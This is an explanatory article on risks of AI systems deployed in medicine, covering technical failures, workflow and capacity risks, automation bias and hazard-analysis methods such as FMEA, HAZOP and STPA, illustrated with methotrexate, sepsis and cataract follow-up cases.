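# Domain-specific and technical risks in deployed AI systems

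## Technical failures, risks of the setting, and the chain that joins them

A deployed AI system can fail technically by missing a case, leaving out a finding or inventing a fact. It can also do harm because of where and how people use it, for instance when nobody in a clinic has time to read what it wrote, or when it refers patients to a service that has no room for them. The two sources of risk affect each other, and researchers have studied the connection most closely in medicine.

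People with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and taking it every day can kill them. Suppose an AI tool drafts a repeat prescription with "daily" instead of "weekly". In one clinic, the prescribing software rejects daily methotrexate orders and a pharmacist reads every refill of a high-risk drug, so the mistake takes a minute to fix. In another, a doctor with forty refills still to sign approves the draft, and the patient goes home with seven times the right dose. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026) use a methotrexate refill as one of five illustrative cases in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*. They argue that the risk of an output depends on the workflow around it, the user's expertise and the means available for checking it. This also applies outside medicine. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), participants at the US National Science Foundation's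 workshop agreed that the same action can be a nuisance in one place and a catastrophe in another. One of their examples was a robot spilling water in a laboratory or in the home of a person who needs assistance.

### Terms

Most of the vocabulary for such events comes from ISO 14971, the international standard on managing the risks of medical devices. The glossary of Scilife, a software vendor, reproduces the standard's definitions of harm, hazard, hazardous situation and risk. The standard's definition of harm includes damage to property and the environment, whereas clinical studies focus mainly on harm to people, including harm from delayed or missing care.

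| Term | Meaning | In the methotrexate case |
|---|---|---|
| Failure cause | The property of the data, training, design or input that produces a technical failure mode | The tool receives an incomplete medication history and a report of daily dosing from an outside pill bottle |
| Technical failure mode | A particular way in which a model's output departs from what it should be | The draft gives the wrong frequency |
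| Hazard | A potential source of harm | A daily methotrexate order sits in the record |
| Hazardous situation | Circumstances in which a person is exposed to a hazard | The doctor is about to sign the order |
| Harm | Injury or damage to a person | The patient suffers methotrexate poisoning |
| Risk | The probability that a harm occurs, combined with its severity | High in the second clinic, low in the first |

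Cause and failure mode need separate names because one failure mode can have several causes, each with its own remedy. A model may wrongly state a methotrexate schedule as "daily" because the medication history is poor, or because it was trained on cancer protocols, which give the drug on other schedules. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) analysed a language model's reviews of 277 patients' medicines in north-west England and recorded why the system failed separately from how the failure appeared.

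"Hazard" is harder to define. Wrong information on a screen does not injure anyone directly, so *Hazard and hazardous situation*, a guide from the consultancy Johner Institute, treats it as one element in a chain that can end in a hazard. The guide also accepts a looser definition, under which a hazard is any outward behaviour or failure of a device that contributes to harm. The looser definition suits software that only gives advice, because such software usually affects patients through somebody's decision.

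Hospitals also use the word "risk" in two senses. ISO 14971 defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and analysts often split that probability into the chance of a hazardous situation and the chance that injury follows. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. ISO (2026), in its guidance on machine learning in medical devices, considers the second definition useful for running a business and applies the first to healthcare. Suppose a hospital buys a note-writing tool to save doctors' time. The chance that the supplier goes bankrupt is a risk to that objective, even if no patient is harmed. The tool might also leave a penicillin allergy out of a note, which is a medical risk even if the tool saves as much time as the hospital hoped.

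The same guidance, which ISO published in June 2026, does not apply to devices that use generative AI or large language models. Makers of medical devices that contain such models can use the parent standard but not its machine-learning supplement.

### Technical failures

Some technical faults come from how a model was developed, and others appear in its output. Distribution shift, in which the data a model meets in use differ from the data developers built it on, is of the first kind. In *One Patient, Many Contexts*, Li, Reis and colleagues (2025) name it as a common reason why a model from one hospital, region or population does worse in another. A model can also do worse as time passes. *Validation is not enough* (2026), a longitudinal study of clinical AI, found that performance degraded after deployment, and it treats a good test result before launch as evidence that is valid only for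 a limited time.

A model can also rely on a misleading cue, something that accompanies an illness in the records but has no medical bearing on it. Bedi, Fries and Shah, in *Why Zero-Shot Clinical Predictions Are Risky*, recommend checking whether models base forecasts on administrative shortcuts such as discharge codes. Ordinary testing may not reveal this problem. ISO's guidance describes a related fault, overfitting, in which a model fits its training data too precisely and fails on new data. The usual sign is a large gap between errors on the training data and on separate test data, but no gap appears if both sets come from the same hospital and contain the same shortcut.

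Another technical failure is a badly chosen prediction target. Developers who want to find the sickest patients may train a model to predict spending instead, because spending is easy to measure. The model can then predict spending very accurately and still misjudge which patients are sickest. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a population-health algorithm of this kind that systematically underestimated how ill Black patients were.

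Poor calibration is a mismatch between the probabilities a model predicts and how often the events occur. For example, of a hundred patients with a predicted risk of 10 per cent, thirty might fall ill. The model may still rank patients in the right order, so a test of ranking alone will miss the fault. But a clinic that uses these predictions to treat everyone with a risk above 20 per cent will leave these patients untreated, though their actual risk is about 30 per cent.

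The failures that matter most in generated text are invention, which medical papers usually call "hallucination", and omission. Normand and colleagues tested a model that repeatedly got the composition of Monomil XL, a brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate, wrong. In three separate cases, it implied that Monomil XL contained the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, was a calcium channel blocker or was an opioid. The same model made an error of omission in several records, where it failed to notice that a patient on methotrexate was not taking folic acid, which doctors prescribe to limit the drug's side effects. An omission is harder to catch than an invented ingredient because the text contains nothing for a reader to look up.

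### Risks of the setting

Workflow is the order in which people do their tasks and hand them on. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* (2026), a scoping review, points out that a model's fit with the workflow depends on more than being placed inside the electronic record. It also depends on who receives the output, when it arrives, what action should follow and whether staff can complete that action within their routines. Even an accurate sepsis warning does not fit the workflow if it reaches a nurse after the patient has left the ward.

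Capacity is the amount of work a service can take on, such as scanner slots, specialist appointments and minutes for checking. Reliance is the degree to which users act on what a tool tells them. The best-known danger in reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026), a white paper for a US society of surgeons, adds confirmation bias. A surgeon who has already settled on a diagnosis may heed the tool only when it agrees, which defeats the purpose of a second opinion.

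The same white paper defines the standard of care as the skill and care that a reasonably competent member of the same specialty would have used in a similar situation. This standard belongs among the risks of the setting because whether a recommendation is wrong often depends on what a competent clinician would have done for the same patient, in the same place and with the same resources.

### Four ways in which the two interact

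There is usually someone who could stop a model's error before it reaches a patient. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) asked evaluators to review the advice that an LLM gave in Kenyan primary care. The evaluators judged 115 responses to contain potentially harmful recommendations. Clinicians appeared to adopt 67 of these at least in part (25 in full and 42 in part) and did not act on the other 48. These figures do not measure injuries to patients.

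The setting can also cause the error. In the methotrexate case of Mui and colleagues, the problem begins when a patient's medication history does not transfer fully from elsewhere, before the model produces any output. AI scribes, which turn recorded consultations into clinical notes, provide further examples. *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* (Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan, 2026) analysed 2,267 passages from 162 Reddit threads in which clinicians discussed these tools. Contributors connected omissions, invented content and misattributed speech with rigid templates, poor integration with the record system, billing pressure and lack of time. Reddit users choose what to post, and nobody checked their reports against patient charts, so the study identifies plausible mechanisms but does not measure how often they operate.

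A third kind of harm can occur even when the system makes no errors. Suppose an eye-screening tool raises referrals from 35 to 50 a week, all of them correct, while the specialist clinic can see only 40 patients a week. The queue grows by ten people every week. After twelve weeks 120 patients are waiting, which is three weeks' work for the clinic, and someone whose disease is moving fast may wait behind people who could safely have waited a year. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe this mechanism in general terms, and a breast screening trial measured how AI can move work downstream. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) describes the trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI replaced the second of two radiologists. Independent human reads fell by half, but arbitration, the extra step that settles disagreements between readers, rose by 38 per cent,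 so a service short of arbitrators would need to find more. Cancer detection held steady, so the trial is evidence that AI displaced work, not that it harmed patients.

Users also affect how much harm an error does, because they may either catch it or follow it. In the breast-screening study, second readers had roughly twice the odds of reaching the correct final decision when a wrong first opinion came from the AI rather than from a human colleague. They seem to have been more willing to overrule the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI reading first (80.8 per cent) than with a human (85.0 per cent), because the AI raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers had set. Readers of fetal scans were less sceptical. *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (2026) reports, from an exploratory analysis, that they followed the AI in 70 per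 cent of its false negatives, although the assistance greatly improved their performance overall. Two tools with identical error rates could therefore do different amounts of harm. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (2026), a scoping review, suggests one reason: users may accept fluent text uncritically, particularly when they lack the time or expertise to verify it.

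### The five-stage pathway

Sebin and Karaman Sebin arrange these interactions along a single path from a weakness in the system to an injury. The spending algorithm can illustrate this path, though everything after the second stage is supposition about how staff might use such a score.

1. *Upstream vulnerability.* A weakness enters through the choice of target, the data, the measurements, the design of the model, a software change or distribution shift. Here, developers choose spending as a stand-in for need.
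2. *AI behaviour.* The weakness appears in the output as a misclassification, an omission, false confidence or an unsafe recommendation. The algorithm gives Black patients scores that understate their illness.
3. *Human and workflow mediation.* Staff accept, question, delay, ignore or verify the output. A care manager who sees only the score has little reason to doubt it.
4. *Decision or system effect.* The response alters testing, treatment, referral, discharge or the allocation of resources. Places on a support programme go to patients who need them less.
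5. *Harm.* Patients suffer injury, delay, unequal access or a breach of privacy. Sebin and Karaman Sebin also include burdens on staff, where these are heavy enough to degrade care.

In ISO 14971 terms, the hazardous situation typically arises around the third stage, when someone is about to act. An error that stops there remains only a technical failure. In the overloaded eye clinic, however, the output at the second stage is correct, and the danger comes from a threshold that does not suit the local service. Sebin and Karaman Sebin want the pathway to keep people from treating every technical failure as an injury or assuming that a correct output must be safe. They also attach a control point to each stage so that someone is responsible for checking it.

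The scheme is a proposal. It comes from a perspective article that cites studies selected to illustrate its argument, without a systematic search or formal grading of the quality of the evidence. Nobody has yet tested the accompanying template of controls prospectively, and it includes no universal threshold for an acceptable rate of error or delay. According to the article, real events may branch, recur, skip stages or stop partway. The stages are therefore best understood as a list of places to look for problems.

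The papers also acknowledge how little of the route from failure to patient any one study covers. Incident reports record injuries but not how many patients used the device without one. Experiments often end with a clinician's decision about an invented patient, and retrospective audits commonly end with the model's output or the decision. The evidence for the individual links is decent, but how often a failure passes through all of them and reaches a patient remains largely unknown.

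### Where technical risk ends

A British doctor who sees ramipril 2.5 mg and ramipril 1.25 mg on a patient's medication list will read them as one daily dose of 3.75 mg, which no single tablet provides. The model studied by Normand and colleagues mistook the second entry for a duplicate and recommended stopping it. The system misunderstood how care in the UK works in the cases of 30 patients, and researchers disagree about what kind of failure this is.

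One camp sees a defect in the model. Normand and colleagues attribute the errors to a gap in its base knowledge, since the sources available for training rarely set out British prescribing conventions. Li and colleagues go further, calling such errors "contextual" and attributing them to a fundamental inability of current models to adjust their behaviour as the specialty, population or local practice changes. They propose a model that adapts during use, without retraining, arguing that staff in an emergency department or a rural clinic have little opportunity to refine their instructions to a tool until it suits their setting. This is a research programme, and their article does not demonstrate such a model.

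Other work extends the category of model failures to output that does not suit the user's location. *Cultural bias in large language models’ ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* (2026) found geographic biases in LLMs that can conflict with best practice where the user works. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* (2026) counts "locally inappropriate" output as hallucination, alongside fabrication. On that definition, advice that is sound in one hospital would be a hallucination in another that does not stock the recommended drug.

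The opposing camp attributes the failures to deployment. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of how LLMs triage patients in Nigerian primary care, found failure modes in both proprietary and open models, unrelated to developer or model size. It concludes that the failures are properties of how models interact with clinical decisions, "not properties of the models themselves", and recommends better prompts and safeguards around the model. For example, a clinic might send a physician every case in which the model advises same-day referral for a patient with severe symptoms. But the evidence doesn't rule out a fault in the models. Models from several developers may fail alike because they share a defect, perhaps from learning from similar text.

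A second finding from the same benchmark is a stronger reason to consider the setting. The best choice depended on how heavily a health system weighted each kind of error, so the properties of the models alone could not determine the ranking. A crude rule that referred everyone immediately did best when missed emergencies mattered most, while a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, did best when limiting the load on the health system mattered most.

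Even a clear classification of risks can separate similar cases. Hashimoto and colleagues sort risks into those of the AI system, the user and the deployment. They classify a surgeon asking a general chatbot for a chemotherapy dose as a system risk, because nobody had adequately trained or validated the chatbot for that task. They classify a surgeon applying a risk score for planned hernia repair to a trauma patient as a user risk, although in both cases the surgeon used a tool for a task on which nobody had tested it.

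Much of the disagreement seems to concern what a model could reasonably know. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* quotes a clinician at Penda Health, a Kenyan provider, who said the AI sometimes recommended drugs unavailable in Kenya or tests not commonly done at that level of facility. Such lapses can be rare. Evaluators in the study by Agweyu and colleagues found problems of cultural or practical fit in only 7 of 1,469 responses. A developer could teach a model which drugs are sold in Kenya or which tablet strengths are sold in Britain, but only the clinic knows when its blood analyser is broken. The ramipril error looks like one the developer could have prevented through training, but the study that reported it cannot confirm this, because the researchers gave the model no British formulary or guidelines and no worked examples. The deployer might also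 have prevented the mistake by adding a sentence about split doses to the model's instructions.

Whether the ramipril error counts as a model defect or a local risk determines who must act. The supplier has to deal with a model defect for every customer, while each hospital has to find local risks for itself. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that, in England, DCB0129 requires manufacturers of health IT to manage clinical risk from design to delivery, and DCB0160 binds the organisation that uses the system. According to the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, that organisation must assess how the system will work in its own setting and identify local risks. It can also demand the manufacturer's safety case report, which lists any controls that the manufacturer has passed on to it.

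Suppliers have an interest in the second reading, but there is also some reason to accept it. ABHI, a British industry body, argued in evidence to the UK's medical devices regulator that a change in an AI tool's performance may reflect problems with the product, the data, the workflow or staff training. It accepts that the manufacturer must then give the deployer a way to identify the cause. Sebin and Karaman Sebin divide responsibility similarly. Developers are responsible for the target, the origin of the data, version control and known limitations, while healthcare organisations are responsible for local testing, workflow, capacity and monitoring. Under their scheme, clinicians need authority to override the tool and enough time to check it.

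Mui and colleagues ask reviewers to find each point at which risk entered or spread, rather than choose between blaming the tool and blaming the clinician. Two reviewers, whose initials match those of two of the paper's authors, classified its five cases and agreed on every item, which is only weak evidence that outsiders would agree about a messy real event. For the methotrexate error, Mui and colleagues propose an automatic check on how often the patient takes the drug, a step to verify the medication history, a warning when outside records are incomplete, a pharmacist's review of high-risk refills and monitoring of similar cases. None of these requires a change to the model, and they would give the clinic several chances to catch the error even if the model kept writing "daily".

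## Hazard analysis: working back from a possible injury to the model

In a hazard analysis, a team asks questions similar to those in the review of the methotrexate error, but before anything has gone wrong. The team names an injury that a tool could contribute to, works out what would have to happen first, and writes requirements to stop it from happening. European Union law requires medical device manufacturers to manage risk but does not prescribe a method, as the scoping review *Reported best practices for effective risk management of medical devices* points out.

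### The probability of harm

Annex C of ISO 14971 labels the two parts of the probability of harm P1 and P2. *Probability of Occurrence* (2023), a discussion thread among regulatory specialists, describes P1 as the probability that a hazardous situation occurs and P2 as the probability that the situation leads to harm. Multiplying them gives the probability of harm:

P(harm) = P1 × P2

Suppose a hospital uses software that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The numbers here are invented. The hospital admits 10,000 patients in a year, and 500 of them have sepsis. The software misses 100 of the patients with sepsis. Doctors and nurses notice 70 of these without its help, and the other 30 get treatment late. Late treatment is the hazardous situation, so P1 is 30 ÷ 10,000, or 0.003. If one in ten of the patients treated late suffers serious harm,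 P2 is 0.1. The probability of harm is then 0.0003 per admission, or 3 patients a year.

Now suppose that staff come to rely on the alert and look less closely at patients it has not flagged. They notice only 40 of the 100 missed cases, so 60 patients get treatment late. P1 doubles to 0.006, and 6 patients suffer serious harm, although the software's accuracy has not changed. To reduce the number harmed to 3 again by improving the model alone, its developers would have to halve the missed cases to 50, by detecting 90 per cent of septic patients instead of 80.

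Analysts divide P1 from P2 at different points. *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices* treats the model's error as the hazardous situation, so its P1 is the error rate and its P2 covers everything that follows. In the invented hospital, that gives 0.01 × 0.03, which is again 0.0003. But when staff become reliant on the alert, this P1 stays at 0.01 while P2 doubles to 0.06. A manufacturer that measures its error rate carefully but takes P2 from old clinical data would not notice the increase. It is safer to use three factors: the rate of misses, the share of misses that staff also fail to notice, and the share of late treatments that end in serious harm. The probability of harm is then 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.1 before staff become reliant and 0.01 × 0.6 × 0.1 afterwards.

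### Three methods applied to a sepsis alert

The calculation is useful only if someone has identified the hazardous situation. Failure mode and effects analysis, HAZOP and STPA are ways of finding such situations, and each tends to find different ones.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from the parts of a system. Engineers have used it since the 1940s, first on military technology and later on the Apollo programme, according to *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024). For the sepsis alert, an analyst would list parts such as the feed of laboratory results, the model, the alert threshold and the screen. The analyst then asks how each part could fail and how that would affect the rest of the system and, ultimately, a patient. If the laboratory feed stops, for example, the model calculates its score from yesterday's results. The score stays low, no alert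 appears and the patient waits for antibiotics. The analyst rates the severity and likelihood of this failure and proposes a control, such as a warning on the screen when results are out of date.

OpenRegulatory's *Risk Table FMEA*, a template for software makers, applies the method to a program that predicts whether a user has Covid. It lists a wrong prediction by the backend separately from a prediction the frontend displays wrongly. Both lead to the same hazard, but a developer would fix them in different places.

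FMEA tends to miss harm that occurs while every part is working. Nurses who come to rely on the sepsis alert may fail to notice sepsis themselves, even though the software still detects 80 per cent of cases and nobody has broken a rule. An analyst could add "nurse fails to notice sepsis" to the list, but the method doesn't prompt them to ask whether the alert makes that failure more common. Small faults can also add up. A slightly slow laboratory feed, a slightly high threshold and a busy ward may each look tolerable in separate rows but together delay treatment dangerously. Rismani and colleagues make the same criticism of analysing AI systems one component at a time. Bills (2023), a consultant who contributed to the forum thread on P1 and P2, also says FMEA is of limited use, but adds that this is true of every risk tool.

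HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, comes from the chemical industry, where teams used it to examine the flow of chemicals through a plant. Variants for software examine the flow of information instead. One of them, SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), uses the guide words "omission", "commission", "early", "late" and "incorrect". "Commission" means that something happens that nobody intended. The team applies each word to each step of the workflow. For the step in which the alert reaches a ward nurse, the results might look like this:

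| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | No alert reaches the nurse | The nurse's handset has lost its connection | Staff start antibiotics late |
| Commission | An alert arrives for a patient without sepsis | The model mistakes the effects of surgery for infection | The patient gets antibiotics needlessly |
| Early | The alert arrives before the patient shows any signs | The threshold is very low | The nurse finds nothing and discounts the next alert |
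| Late | The alert arrives after the patient has changed wards | The software runs only every six hours | The new ward does not see the alert |
| Incorrect | The alert names the wrong patient | Two records have been confused | Staff treat one patient and overlook another |

The team then looks for causes further back in the workflow. An alert may be late because the score was late, and the score may be late because a blood sample sat in a tray.

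HAZOP covers timing and handovers better than a list of parts does, but it is weaker on effects that feed back into their own causes. Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, observe that HAZOP and SHARD do not explicitly model feedback loops, the adjustment of trust or how clinicians interpret explanations. In the table, a nurse who finds nothing after one alert discounts the next. If enough nurses do so, the hospital may raise the threshold to regain their attention, and the software will then miss more cases. A HAZOP team could record each of these events, but the worksheet does not show how one leads to another.

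System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with those connections. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed it from the idea that safety is a property of a whole system and depends on adequate control. Rismani and colleagues applied it to three AI systems, including a sepsis alert being developed in the Netherlands for premature babies. Their analysis of the alert shows how STPA's four steps work.

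1. *Define losses and hazards.* The losses were death or injury of an infant, wasted time, damage to the physician's reputation and loss of privacy. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that could lead to a loss, such as a clinician misdiagnosing the infant.
2. *Draw the control structure.* The diagram shows who or what controls each process, through which actions, and what feedback comes back. It can include software, individuals and whole teams. A physician who is free to ignore the alert has control over it, but if the hospital makes its use mandatory, the alert constrains the physician.
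3. *Find unsafe control actions.* Analysts ask whether harm could follow if someone takes an action, fails to take it, takes it at the wrong time or continues it for the wrong length of time. One unsafe action was for the data team to choose input variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. A model trained on these could score well in tests and still be useless as an early warning, because it would in effect be waiting for the doctor.
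4. *Find loss scenarios.* These explain why someone might take the unsafe action, for example because feedback is missing or because they misunderstand the system. A physician who does not know why the alarm went off might order the wrong laboratory test. The analysts then write safety requirements that address the scenarios.

In the invented hospital, STPA would lead analysts to the problem of nurses relying on the software. A nurse's decision to examine a patient who looks unwell is a control action, and omitting it can be unsafe. A nurse might omit it because they take the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is well. The diagram would also show that nobody tells the ward which cases the software has missed, so the nurse has no reason to think otherwise. A possible requirement is that the hospital send each ward a monthly list of missed cases.

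Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that STPA has limitations. It describes relationships as control and feedback, which poorly fits joint decisions and social influence. For instance, a junior doctor may trust the alert simply because a respected consultant does, and no arrow on the diagram represents that influence. The analysis takes time and expertise, and its results depend on the analysts' values. None of the four steps produces a probability, so STPA can identify reliance as a danger but can't estimate how many patients it harms.

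The other two systems in the study were software that sets insulin doses without a human in the loop and image generators that artists use for storyboards. A common problem in all three was missing feedback between teams, for instance when developers trained a model on data that another group had collected earlier. Rismani and colleagues drew on their experience to write a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems) for people with no training in system safety. They argue that PHASE makes clear who has the power to prevent each harm. Four graduate students tried out a draft of the guideline. For the infant sepsis alert, the researchers relied mainly on a published paper and a preliminary meeting with the project's developers. The study is good evidence that analysts can apply STPA to AI, but the researchers did not test whether the resulting requirements make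 anyone safer.

### From an abrupt change of dose to a different model

Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, traced a clinical hazard to how a model was trained, changed the training and measured the result. They started with a published model that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. The model uses reinforcement learning, a technique in which software learns which actions earn the most reward. In their version, the largest reward depended on whether the patient was alive after 90 days. The data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records.

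Jia and colleagues first designed a workflow for the tool. The doctor chooses a dose, sees the model's recommendation, and then makes the final decision. Most advisory systems show their advice first. The team reversed the order so that later studies could measure how much the model changes doctors' minds.

Two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and an intensive-care consultant then applied the SHARD guide words to the delivery of vasopressors. They identified six hazards, including a missing dose, a delayed dose and the wrong drug. They pursued one of the six, a sudden change between two consecutive doses. Norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so a change in dose affects the patient quickly. A sharp drop can cause dangerously low blood pressure, and a sharp rise can disturb the heart's rhythm. A reviewer who looked at each dose separately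 could easily miss this hazard, since both doses might be reasonable on their own.

Working backwards from the hazard, the team found 19 possible causes. Some had nothing to do with AI, such as a kinked line or a nurse's error in calculating the dose. Others involved bad input data, such as another patient's test results. One was that the model recommends a sharp change and the doctor accepts it, perhaps because of automation bias. Five causes lay in the development of the model:

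- its inputs did not describe the patient's condition well enough;
- its reward was too coarse;
- its cost function, the quantity that training tries to minimise, was inappropriate;
- its settings were poorly tuned;
- its training data were unsuitable.

The main safety requirement was that sudden changes in the recommended dose "shall be close to clinician practice". Five supporting requirements each addressed one of the causes in the model's development.

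Jia and colleagues then checked the original model against the main requirement. The model chooses between five levels of vasopressor, with median doses from 0 to 0.786 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. The team classed any dose change of more than 0.75 as large. Among 2,160 test patients, clinicians had made a large change at least once for 60, while the original model recommended one for 756.

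They responded with two main alterations. They gave the model a new input, the relative change from the previous vasopressor dose, so that it could take the size of a jump into account. They also added a penalty to the cost function:

λ₂ × max(|V_change| − 0.75, 0)

V_change is the recommended dose minus the previous dose. The penalty is zero for any change up to 0.75 and grows with the change beyond that. The constant λ₂ sets the penalty's weight in training. After retraining, the number of patients with a large change fell by 77.5 per cent.

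| Source of the doses | Patients with at least one large change | Share of 2,160 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 | 3% |
| Original model | 756 | 35% |
| Modified model | 170 | 8% |

Jia and colleagues concluded that the modified model met the requirement. That is a matter of judgement, because the requirement does not define how close is close enough, and the model still recommended large changes for almost three times as many patients as clinicians did. Going by the median doses, only a jump between no drug and the highest level counts as large. A jump from the lowest active level (0.04) to the highest (0.786) is a change of 0.746, so it is neither counted as large nor penalised. The published figures group such jumps with small and medium changes, so some of the improvement could come from replacing large jumps with slightly smaller ones.

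The test used past records, and no patient received the recommended doses. It does not show whether the modified model would save more lives than doctors do, or whether smoother dosing has drawbacks. Jia and colleagues present the work as preparation for a pilot study and a clinical trial. The test is still unusually concrete evidence for hazard analysis. A general test of the model's performance might not have revealed the abrupt changes, and the team looked for them because a clinician and safety engineers had asked what could injure a patient. The hazard also needs controls outside the model, and the team's diagrams include infusion pump alarms and nurses who raise concerns with the doctor.

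### Diagnostic software and a telephone agent

For Jia and colleagues, the doctor's trust in the model was one cause among 19. Hagiwara and colleagues made it their main subject. They used STPA to study how clinicians interact with software that helps diagnose disease from medical data, and they excluded faults in the data and the algorithm from the analysis. They identified five hazards:

- clinicians rely too heavily on the software;
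- clinicians are averse to its advice;
- its explanations are unclear or inconsistent;
- communication between clinician and software breaks down;
- the clinician's understanding does not match the output.

From these they derived 12 unsafe control actions, such as accepting a diagnosis without adequate review, and 22 loss scenarios. In one scenario, the clinician misreads the software's technically correct explanation because it does not fit how the clinician thinks about the case. The study ends with six design guidelines: clear explanations, visible information on the system's status and confidence, further explanation on request, prompts that encourage reflection, consistency between explanations, and a low mental load.

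Hagiwara and colleagues also built a prototype screen with an "agreement score". Techniques for showing which features of an image influenced a model do not always give the same answer, and the score is meant to make clinicians more careful when the techniques disagree. The researchers tested this on 40 images of moles and melanomas, without any clinicians taking part. Two techniques that highlight regions of the image had an average overlap of only 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two that rank the importance of medical concepts agreed better, with an average similarity of 0.70.

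These results give little support to the agreement score. The researchers class agreement of 0.4 or less as low. With an average overlap of 0.13 and a variance of 0.01, the great majority of images must score below that, so a warning based on overlap would appear almost every time, and clinicians would probably learn to ignore it. The study's example is an unusual mole that the model confidently labelled a melanoma. Its overlap score of 0.363 is supposed to prompt a second look, yet it is far above the average for the test images. Hagiwara and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can agree on a wrong diagnosis and disagree on a correct one. The hazards they list are plausible, but their planned user studies will need to test whether the guidelines reduce them.

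In a doctoral thesis at the University of York, *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)*, Aftab (2025) analysed a system already in use, under the pseudonym Hinata. It phones NHS patients after cataract surgery, asks about five symptoms (redness, severe pain, disturbed vision, new floaters and flashing lights) and decides whether the hospital should see the patient again. Hinata, which is not a large language model, transcribes each answer, sorts it into one of a fixed set of meanings and continues with a structured conversation.

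Aftab used SHARD to examine the information passed between the patient, the software and the human supervisor. Most of the failures that could endanger a patient began in the component that interprets answers. For example, if its training data contain too few ways of describing a symptom, it may misread a patient's answer, and the hospital may then miss a detached retina. Aftab grouped the findings into four failure modes. The software can misinterpret an answer or record a symptom wrongly, and the supervisor can enter an invalid judgement or delay a referral. These failures lead to four hazards: too few referrals, too many referrals, late referrals and confusion of one patient with another.

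Developers and clinicians then scored the hazards for severity and likelihood in workshops. Failing to refer a patient who needed it scored 4 for severity and 2 for likelihood, giving a product of 8, which fell in the "undesirable" category. Unnecessary referral scored 2 × 2 = 4, which was acceptable. Unlike P1 and P2, these numbers are ranks on a scale, so a score of 8 does not mean twice as much harm as a score of 4.

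The group rated missed referrals as unlikely because Hinata confirms key symptoms, reads a summary back to the patient and has human reviewers. However, the reviewers check a call only when the software is uncertain or the call is part of a routine sample. If the software records "no pain" with high confidence for a patient who is in pain, and the call is not in the sample, only the patient can correct the mistake.

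The analysis also produced requirements for the model and its data. The model must identify meanings with at least 90 per cent accuracy, recognise at least 90 per cent of statements about critical symptoms and detect at least 90 per cent of answers outside its scope. Developers must supply at least 20 different training phrases for each symptom, and must retrain the model every quarter or whenever its accuracy in use drops by more than 3 per cent. Stakeholders agreed on the 90 per cent thresholds using internal statistics. A model could meet them and still overlook one in ten reports of a critical symptom. Aftab relies on the later safeguards to catch these, but does not calculate how many complications would still be missed.

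Aftab built a prototype that calculates insulin doses for patients with diabetes in pregnancy, and the hazard analysis exposed a problem that the design could not yet solve. If the software misreads a number with high confidence and the wrong value is plausible, the error could pass all of its checks. Aftab marked that part of the safety argument as unfinished.

Aftab evaluated the Hinata analysis by interviewing one technical specialist who had helped design the system and two clinicians who knew the follow-up service. The two sessions lasted about 40 and 30 minutes. The participants considered the hazards realistic and found the structured argument useful for governance. No patients took part, and Aftab analysed the interviews alone. The interviews show that insiders recognised the listed hazards, but they are much weaker evidence that the list is complete, because people who know a system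 well may share its analyst's blind spots.

### Imagination and guesswork

Critics can object that analysts list only the hazards they can imagine, and there is some evidence for this. Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Assurance of Medication Safety using Machine Learning*, mention accidents involving drones such as the Watchkeeper, whose causes were very different from those predicted in the initial safety analysis. Guide words and control diagrams make a team ask questions it might have skipped, but they cover only the steps and relationships that somebody has drawn. Hagiwara and colleagues say that their scenarios cover the full space of relevant failures in the interaction between clinicians and AI, but they also concede, more convincingly, that no hazard analysis can guarantee completeness.

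A better answer is to compare the list with what happens in practice. The medication study did this for beta-blockers, heart drugs that some patients need to keep taking after chest surgery. Experts used SHARD to list reasons why a patient might not get the drug, and the researchers then examined 7,202 hospital encounters in MIMIC-III. The data largely supported the experts. Among patients who had taken beta-blockers before chest surgery, the estimated chance of getting them afterwards was 45 per cent with normal blood pressure and 24 per cent with low blood pressure. Missing the drug was also associated with a higher estimated probability of atrial fibrillation, a disturbance of the heart's rhythm, at 60 per cent without it and 49 per cent with it. These associations do not prove cause and effect.

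The data neither supported nor refuted one of the expected causes. The experts thought that epidural pain relief might lower a patient's blood pressure and so lead nurses to withhold the drug. But among the 141 epidural cases that the researchers examined more closely, no patient had both undergone chest surgery and taken beta-blockers beforehand, so the records contained almost nobody in whom this could have happened. The database also lacked information on understaffing and pump failures, two other causes on the experts' list, so the researchers could not use it to check those either.

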